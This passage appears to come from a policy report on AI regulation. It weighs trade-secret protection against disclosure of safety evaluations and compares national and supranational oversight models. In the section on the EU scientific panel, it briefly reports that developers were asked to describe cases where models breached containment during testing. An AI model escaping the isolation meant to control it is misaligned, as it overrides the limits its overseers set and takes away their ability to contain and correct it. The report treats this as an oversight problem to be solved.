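The glyphosate rule doesn't apply directly, because a model's answers are not emissions into air, water or soil. Anyone who asks to see an AI evaluation must therefore show an overriding public interest in the ordinary way, and EU courts have usually required more than a general appeal to openness.

The court's reasoning still fits AI well. Two expert bodies had reached opposite conclusions, and outsiders could not find out why without reading the methods. The same will happen when a developer and a testing institute disagree about a model. The distinction between worst realistic conditions and unforeseeable ones is also useful for judging tests run without safeguards. Attackers do get past safeguards, so these tests show a realistic worst case, though a developer may object that they don't reflect normal use.

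The EU could write a similar rule for AI, deeming there to be an overriding public interest in disclosing the results of tests for systemic risk and as much of the method as outsiders need to check those results. The Commission still wouldn't have to publish instructions for an attack, because Regulation 1049/2001 has a separate exception for public security that a public interest in disclosure can't override.

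The medicines rulings apply more directly because they interpret the same exception that an AI developer would use. To meet the Court's standard, a developer would have to point to a specific passage in its Model Report, such as the paragraph on its training data, and explain what a rival could do with it, rather than just stamp "confidential" on every page of a 200-page report.

Even so, the AI Office might publish less than the EMA, for three reasons. First, the EMA wanted to release the reports, and the courts upheld its decision. Those rulings are much less help to someone seeking documents from an agency that prefers secrecy, although such an agency must also explain how disclosure would do harm. Second, the EMA had finished its procedure before anyone asked for the files, whereas the AI Office supervises a model for as long as it is on the market and may claim that an investigation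 is still open. Third, a court would have to reconcile the right of access with Article 78, and could decide that Model Reports deserve a general presumption of confidentiality.

Medicines and AI also differ economically. EU law gives the maker of a new medicine several years during which competitors can't rely on its data to get a copy approved, so the maker can publish its data and keep much of its advantage. An AI developer has no such protection, and a rival could use a published training method immediately.

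### The American rule

American federal law gives companies more protection. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold "confidential" commercial information obtained from companies. From 1974, lower courts generally required proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected this test in 2019, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food-stamp payments, and a trade association fought the request. The Court ruled six to three that information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The other three justices would also have required proof of genuine harm.

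| Case | Documents | What the objecting side had to prove | Who won |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTC v EMA (2020) | Clinical study report | Which passages would harm it and how, before the agency decided | The agency, which wanted to disclose |
| MSD v EMA (2020) | Toxicology reports | The same | The agency, which wanted to disclose |
| Glyphosate cases (2019) | Cancer and toxicity studies | That the studies did not relate to emissions; commercial harm was irrelevant | The people who asked for the studies |
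| Argus Leader (2019) | Food-stamp payments to each shop | That shops kept the figures private and the government had assured them of privacy | The shops' trade association |

Nearly everything that a developer gives CAISI under a confidentiality agreement would pass the Argus Leader test, including evidence that a safety test was badly run. Results that CAISI produces itself are less likely to qualify, because the exception covers information "obtained from a person", and courts have generally held that this excludes an agency's own analysis unless it reveals what a company submitted. A regulator that runs its own tests is therefore freer to publish than one that reads the developer's, unless it has promised secrecy in return for access.

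Before developers hand over their files, Congress should also settle what an AI regulator may publish. In a 1984 case about pesticide data that Monsanto had given the EPA, the Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property, so the government may owe a company compensation if it publishes data that it had formally promised to keep secret. A company that submitted its data knowing that the law allowed publication has no such claim.

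### Redactions in California and New York

California lets the developer make the first decision about what to redact. Under SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer may redact its published safety documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

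The weakness in SB 53's redaction rules is that they give no office an express right to read the unredacted document. To see it, the Attorney General would have to suspect a false redaction and use general powers of investigation. A separate ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk helps somewhat, because a developer that publishes one good result and redacts two bad ones may have violated it.

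Reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of the risks from internal use are fully exempt from public-records requests. The legislature justified this by saying they might contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That is a good reason during an incident, but the exemption has no end date, so it still applies years after the developer has retired the model. The public will have to rely on the state's yearly anonymised reports, which start in 2027. Officials may pass incident reports to the legislature or other agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets.

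SB 53 completely overrides secrecy in one situation. A developer can't use a contract to stop employees who work on critical safety risks from telling the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive likewise protects people who reveal a secret to expose wrongdoing and protect the general public interest.

New York almost adopted a stronger rule. The version the governor signed in December 2025 required large developers to make unredacted safety protocols available to the state's homeland security division and the Attorney General, and to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An amendment in March 2026 removed both duties and brought the law closer to California's, according to Wiley's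 *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text has California's redaction rule and a similar exemption from records requests.

But New York's new office can fix some of this without the legislature. The New York State Senate's text authorises the office to consider further reporting and publication requirements, including information about what happened after an incident. The office could start by requiring developers to send it unredacted versions of everything they publish.

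### The companies' case

Developers spend heavily on methods that a competitor could copy for almost nothing. If publication wipes out their advantage, they have less reason to invest, including in safety research. Copying can also happen where the regulator has no authority. PTC told Outsourcing-Pharma (*EMA data transparency regulation upheld in ‘landmark rulings’*, 2018) that competitors could use its documents to get rival versions of Translarna approved in other countries. A European court can't prevent that, nor could it stop a foreign laboratory from using a published training recipe.

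Companies also fear leaks from the regulator. The risk grows with the number of people who can open a file. If each of them had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in a given year, the annual risk would be 0.5% with five readers and 13% with 140, roughly the staff of the whole AI Office. For a secret worth €1 billion, the expected annual loss would be €5 million with five readers and €130 million with 140. California already restricts reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know. The AI Office should do the same for training methods, and could read the most sensitive documents on the developer's premises without taking a copy.

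These are good arguments for protecting recipes, but not for hiding the scores of safety tests.

### The critics' case

Critics worry that developers will claim trade secrecy to hide poor work as well as to protect valuable methods. Suppose a developer tested a model's hacking ability for only two hours and redacted the length of the test as part of its "proprietary evaluation method". The public would see a reassuring result without knowing that the test was so short that the result is nearly worthless. Outsiders couldn't challenge the redaction because they wouldn't know what it covered. METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic showed that even a skilled evaluator with good access may be unable to publish its best evidence.

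One way to decide whether a trade secret should give way is to ask why disclosure would lose the developer money. If it's because a rival could copy the information, the secret deserves protection, and the public should get a summary. If it's because customers would learn about a danger, the information should be published, since secrecy would let the developer profit from their ignorance.

A description of a safeguard may reveal a secret technique and also show that the safeguard fails against half of all attacks. The regulator can usually publish the failure rate and leave out the technique. If it can't separate them, it should publish both if people need the information to protect themselves or to check the regulator's verdict, and a summary wouldn't be enough.

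### Making secrecy claims honest

The simplest remedy is to require a reason for each redaction. California and New York do this, but a developer might give only "trade secret" as its reason. The EU Court's standard is better. The developer should have to tell the regulator, in confidence and by a fixed deadline, what each redacted passage contains, who could exploit it and how. If the developer misses the deadline, the regulator should publish the passage unless doing so would endanger the public.

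Somebody must then check the reasons for the redactions. The audits that California dropped from SB 53 were to start late to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. Reviewing redactions needs less capacity than auditing. One lawyer and one engineer with access to the unredacted text could get through a typical report in days. The developer should be able to appeal to a court before publication, because secrecy can't be restored afterward.

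Review works best if false claims of secrecy are penalized. Suppose hiding an embarrassing passage is worth €100,000 to a developer, and reviewers check one claim in five. A false claim then succeeds 80% of the time, for an expected gain of €80,000. The penalty for a rejected claim would have to be €400,000 to offset that gain, since 0.2 × €400,000 = €80,000. If reviewers check every claim, even a small penalty is enough, and checking every claim is realistic with about ten frontier developers. The penalty should apply only to claims with no reasonable basis, or developers will stop protecting real secrets.

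Expiry dates would suit AI well because its methods age quickly. If a training method is worth $160 million when a model comes out and loses half its value every six months, it is worth $10 million after two years and less than $200,000 after five. The rate is a guess, but EU law already treats age as a reason to end confidentiality. In *Baumeister*, a 2018 case about a German financial regulator's files, the Court of Justice ruled that business information at least five years old has normally lost its confidentiality, unless the company shows that it is still essential to its commercial position. For frontier AI, two years would be a reasonable starting point, with an extension if the developer proves that it still uses the method and that rivals have not discovered it.

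An expiry date for a trade secret is useful only if someone still has the document to release. Californian developers are allowed to destroy the unredacted version after five years, and Article 78 obliges European authorities to delete data they no longer need. Legislators who want secrets to expire should require an archive to keep the originals until the release date, preferably offline and outside the regulator's network.

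## Should it be national or supranational?

Frontier developers sell the same models in most of the world, so several governments may ask for the same confidential files and run the same tests. A supranational regulator could do this once for all of them, but it would have less direct access to the courts and secret services that a national regulator can call on. Europe has already moved part of its AI and banking supervision to the supranational level, and nuclear inspectors have worked internationally for decades.

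### Models in Brussels, systems at home

The AI Office supervises models, and national authorities supervise most systems built on them. The AI Office also supervises systems from the model's own developer, including those from other companies in its group, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, so the boundary depends on ownership rather than danger. For example, two recruitment tools might run on the same model and reject older applicants for the same reason. If the model's developer sells one and a Spanish software firm sells the other, the AI Office supervises the first and a Spanish authority supervises the second, and they may reach different conclusions.

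The split makes sense as a form of selectivity. Few people can test frontier models, so it helps to bring them together in one office, while national authorities know the local language and employment law. The split causes difficulty when a fault in the model shows up in the system. The Spanish authority can see that the tool rejects older people, but it may not be able to see why. If it can't get the information itself, it can ask the AI Office under Article 75 of the Act, and the Office has up to 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. This procedure is largely untried because most duties for high-risk systems such as recruitment tools start only in December 2027.

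### How the scientific panel raises an alert

The AI Office's panel of 60 independent experts can issue a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that the model is powerful enough to fall under the rules on systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. A majority of the members, 31 if every seat is filled, must vote for the alert. The Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, but this period starts only when the alert is complete, and the Office can ask for more information at any time before it decides.

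The panel has limited access to evidence. The member in charge of a task needs the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members, to request a developer's documents, and the Office can refuse. If it agrees, only that member and up to two colleagues may read them. At least 28 of the 31 votes for an alert based on those documents must therefore come from people who haven't seen them, and a cautious expert may vote no for that reason alone. The Commission could fix this by letting a small group with full access issue an alert. It should also require the Office to explain why it closes an alert, since the regulation requires reasons only when the Office refuses a request for information or support.

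Nationality also affects who can join the panel. The Commission must appoint between one and three qualified applicants from each country in the EU and the wider European Economic Area. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these countries. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 11 members from elsewhere, one below the limit, and seven European countries already have three. The quotas stop a few countries from dominating the panel, but the Commission may have to pass over a better expert because of their nationality.

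The Commission was slow to recruit the panel. It opened applications in June 2025 and appointed the panel on 1 June 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026), two months before the Office gained its enforcement powers.

The panel has since been useful without issuing an alert. The AI Office asked its first safety questions in August, but apparently didn't ask how developers isolate models during tests. After a special meeting on 9 October, the panel contributed questions for new requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the companies had to describe every case in which a model had breached containment, whether it affected the EU, and what they had changed. These were the right questions, but they came at least ten weeks after the July break-ins.

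The Office also still relies heavily on what developers report about themselves. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter in which civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers ask the EU to build its own capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

### The European Central Bank and the riskiest banks

The European Central Bank (ECB) has directly supervised the euro area's largest banks since November 2014, partly because national supervisors had often been too protective of their own country's banks. The ECB supervises any bank with assets above €30 billion. According to Banco de España's *The banks supervised by the ECB under the SSM*, it also supervises banks that are large relative to the national economy, among the three most significant in their country, very active across borders, or dependent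 on European rescue funds. National authorities supervise the rest. The ECB can make exceptions, for example by leaving a very small bank that meets one of these criteria to its national supervisor.

Legislators could use a similar combination for AI. The AI Act already combines a compute threshold with case-by-case designation, but it applies to risks at EU level, so a model on which Malta's hospitals depended might never qualify. The banking rules would cover a bank that mattered as much to Malta, because a bank can also qualify through its importance to its own country.

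Joint teams of ECB and national staff supervise each large bank, as the Bundesbank's *Cooperation in the Single Supervisory Mechanism* explains. National staff know the bank and the local law, and ECB staff can compare it with banks elsewhere. But the ECB depends on national authorities for most of its inspectors. In its reply to a critical audit, the ECB (2023) wrote that it provided only about 7% of the staff for on-site work. In 2021 it could not find staff for 10% of one group of priority investigations and 26% of another. A central regulator may therefore choose the right targets but lack the staff to inspect them.

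The European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's institutions, focused its audit on the 2021 round of supervision, including ten banks with many bad loans. According to Paperjam, the auditors thought the ECB assessed risks well but used its tools inefficiently. Reuters' *Audit finds holes in ECB's management of bank credit risk* (2023) reports that the ECB was often too lenient, especially with the worst performers. For the riskiest banks, it tended to set extra capital requirements at the bottom of its own range. It was also slow, and the auditors advised it to issue final decisions within ten months of the date its data described.

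The ECB admitted that its yearly review took a long time but defended its gradual approach. It argued that moving faster could have hurt the wider economy, and that banks with more uncovered bad loans needed more time to deal with them. Banks held €866 billion of bad loans in early 2017, when the ECB published its guidance, and the amount had fallen by 48% by the end of 2020.

Bad loans did fall, but without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the fall was due to the ECB's patience. The argument for patience also doesn't carry over well to AI. A bad loan loses value over years, and a bank can set money aside for it, whereas a developer may replace its model within ten months, and a stolen model can spread in a day. Moving bank supervision from national governments to the ECB did not by itself make the supervisor firm.

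The ECB's funding for supervision would be easier to copy. The ECB spent €577.5 million on supervision in 2021, according to the European Court of Auditors' *ECB supervision of banks' credit risk needs improvement*. That is about €5.3 million for each of the 110 banks it supervised directly, although some of the money went on overseeing smaller banks. At the same rate, a regulator overseeing ten frontier developers would have a budget of about €53 million a year.

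### The nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must open all their nuclear material to inspection. The five recognised nuclear powers choose which sites to offer.

The International Atomic Energy Agency decides what to inspect based on how much nuclear material a country has and how quickly someone could make a weapon from it. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb, and aims to detect the loss of separated plutonium within a month and of low-enriched uranium within a year. It also works out the quickest ways each country could get a bomb and concentrates its inspections on them.

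Inspectors don't have to open every container. If a store holds N containers, and a country would have to empty d of them to get enough for a bomb, the number to check is roughly

n = N × (1 − β^(1/d)),

where β is the chance of missing the theft that the agency will accept. Suppose a store holds 100 containers with 2 kilograms of plutonium each. A country would have to empty four, so for a 90% chance of detection the inspectors must check 100 × (1 − 0.1^(1/4)), or about 44.

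Nuclear inspectors can detect stolen plutonium because the theft leaves an empty container. An AI inspectorate could similarly count the chips in a data centre and check whether their owner had reported a large training run. But it couldn't count copies of a model, since copying leaves the original in place, and it couldn't work out what a model can do from the number of chips its developer used.

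The IAEA keeps what it learns confidential. Its standard inspection agreement allows it to pass specific information only to its 35-country board and to staff who need it. It can publish summary figures on nuclear material if the countries concerned agree. An additional protocol, which many countries have signed, lets a host country restrict what inspectors see of sensitive equipment, as long as the inspectors can still settle their question another way. Countries can also reject individual inspectors. A similar agreement could let AI inspectors check a test result without copying the model. But the public would learn even less than under the AI Act, because governments would control publication.

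The IAEA depends on others to enforce its findings because its members let it inspect them but kept most of the power to punish for themselves. It can demand that a country correct a violation, cut off technical help and suspend membership rights. For anything stronger, it has to report the country to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. The Council first imposed sanctions on Iran in December 2006, more than four years after an exiled opposition group revealed the country's undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. The IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its obligations in September 2005 and reported it to the Council the following February.

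Some leaders nevertheless want a similar agency for AI. On 21 September 2026, Finland and Norway launched a call for an international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring governments together when models cross a danger threshold. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The signatories of the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) come from 20 countries and the European Commission.

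The United States and China, home to nearly all frontier developers, are not among the countries calling for global oversight of frontier AI, and neither are Britain and France (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The day after the call was launched, President Trump told the UN that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). An agency without these countries would have no right to inspect most frontier models.

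### Recognising each other's approvals

Countries could instead test their own companies' models and accept each other's verdicts. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) suggests a version of this in which other governments sign reciprocity agreements with the United States, so that a model verified by Google's proposed industry-run body would automatically count as verified in their countries. The paper doesn't specify whether the United States would have to accept foreign approvals in return.

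Under mutual recognition, a developer goes through one review instead of ten, and the government that does the testing can use its own classified knowledge. Small countries benefit from tests they could not run themselves.

An approval under Google's plan might mean little. At first, auditors would check only whether a developer had followed its own safety framework. They would work from a predefined set of documents and send their final reports confidentially to the American body, so a foreign regulator would have to accept the verdict without the right to read the evidence. According to Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI governance plan draws the boundaries of what counts as harm*, developers would also help to fund and govern the body that issued the verdict. Any resulting leniency would spread to every country that had signed.

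Countries that recognise another country's safety approvals should be able to withdraw that recognition, as the case of the Boeing 737 MAX shows. Other authorities had largely relied on the American approval of the plane. After the second crash, China grounded it on 11 March 2019, the EU on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. If recognition had been irrevocable, passengers elsewhere would have had to wait for the American regulator to correct its own mistake.

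A second test can also catch flaws that the first one missed. If two teams each miss a dangerous flaw 30% of the time, and their misses are independent, both miss it 9% of the time. A sensible agreement would therefore give the other country's regulator the full report, let it repeat some of the tests, and allow it to suspend recognition immediately if it gave reasons.

### The Manchester Compact

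Britain is trying to reach an AI agreement that includes the United States and China. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use Britain's presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out the compact's four aims. People should be able to tell when AI goes wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public good.

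Leaders would sign the compact at a summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait that long to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. UK AISI will therefore publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

The G20 has no inspectors or court, and its members act by consensus, so Trump could block the compact. He wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). The compact will probably be either vague enough for everyone to sign or silent on the hardest questions, such as who may stop a release.

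Canada has proposed a "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, says the proposed board would evaluate models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reports that on 3 December he would not say whether anyone had agreed to create it.

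| Proposal | What it would bind states to do | What they could still do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's reciprocity agreements | Accept models that the American body has verified | Decline to sign; the United States might not have to accept foreign approvals | Proposed |
| Manchester Compact | Nothing in law, unless members negotiate a treaty; politically, to pursue the four aims | Set their own thresholds and penalties, or none | Text planned for November 2027 |
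| Finnish and Norwegian call | Nothing; it asks UN members to "explore" an institution | Ignore it | Signed by leaders of 20 countries and the Commission |
| Technology stability board | Probably nothing, if it works like its model in finance | Reject its recommendations | Unconfirmed |

A compact that isn't binding can still be useful if governments copy it into their own laws. If ten countries adopted the same incident form and deadline, a developer could file one report for all of them, and each country could fine a developer that didn't file. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* also calls for enforceable standards, with governments and civil society helping to write the ones that AI executives have offered to develop.

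### What moves up well, and what doesn't

Moving supervision above the state makes a regulator more independent. A French minister can't order the ECB to spare a French bank. But a powerful country can still put pressure on a supranational body, through threats such as the tariffs the United States has threatened against the EU, or through funding. The United States pays about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget. A body with many funders would be harder for one country to pressure.

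The case for pooling experts is stronger. The Associated Press reports that the American testing body receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Most countries have far less. If 20 countries each hired ten specialists, they would need 200 people, more than the labour market may be able to supply. Each team would still be too small to cover both cyber and biological risks, which a shared team of 60 could do. Burnham has already offered other countries the help of UK AISI, which is a quicker way to share expertise than founding an agency.

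Speed is the main argument for keeping some powers national. The American government restricted Fable 5 within two weeks of its release because a single department could do so by letter. A supranational body usually has to consult its members first, and some of them may want to protect the developer. In an emergency, each country should therefore be able to suspend a model on its own territory and consult the others afterwards. Such a suspension would do little once the model's weights were published, so the country where the developer is based matters most.

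Governments also tend not to share classified evidence with other countries. The NSA is unlikely to share its hacking test with an agency whose staff come from dozens of countries. Even within the EU, the treaties let member states withhold information if they think disclosing it would harm their essential security interests, so the AI Office may have to judge a model's hacking ability without the best evidence. The joint banking teams suggest a partial solution. A national tester with a security clearance could run the secret part of an evaluation and give the shared team only the verdict, its margin of error and a written description of the danger. The shared team would have to take the verdict on trust, so a second country with its own secret test should check it where possible.

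Democratic control is weakest in a global agency. The European Parliament can question the ECB's head of supervision in public, but the IAEA answers to a board of member governments. If such a board decided to withhold a model that citizens of a small country relied on, they would have almost no say. Weak democratic control matters less when the agency only reports how dangerous a model is and elected governments decide how much danger to accept.
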